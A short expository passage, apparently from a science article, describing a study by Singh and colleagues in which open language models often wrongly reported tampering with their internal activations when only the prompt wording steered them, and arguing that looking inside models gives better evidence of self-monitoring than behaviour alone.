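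Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they used the wording of the prompt to push the model towards a concept and did not tamper with its internal activity. A model that could recognise tampering should have reported none. The four open models they tested often reported tampering, even after the researchers had told them how to distinguish the two situations. These errors suggest that the models were responding to anything unusual. The result may not apply to the Claude models, which Singh and colleagues could not test in this way.

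Singh and colleagues also caution against relying on behaviour alone. A programmer could write a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number exceeds a threshold. The program's reports and errors would depend directly on its internal state, but few people would say that it understood anything about that state. Singh and colleagues would therefore also look inside the model for a process that represents its other processes and that researchers can disrupt separately. If disrupting it made the model's reports about its focus worse but left its ordinary answers unchanged, that would be better evidence of self-monitoring than any resemblance to human mistakes.
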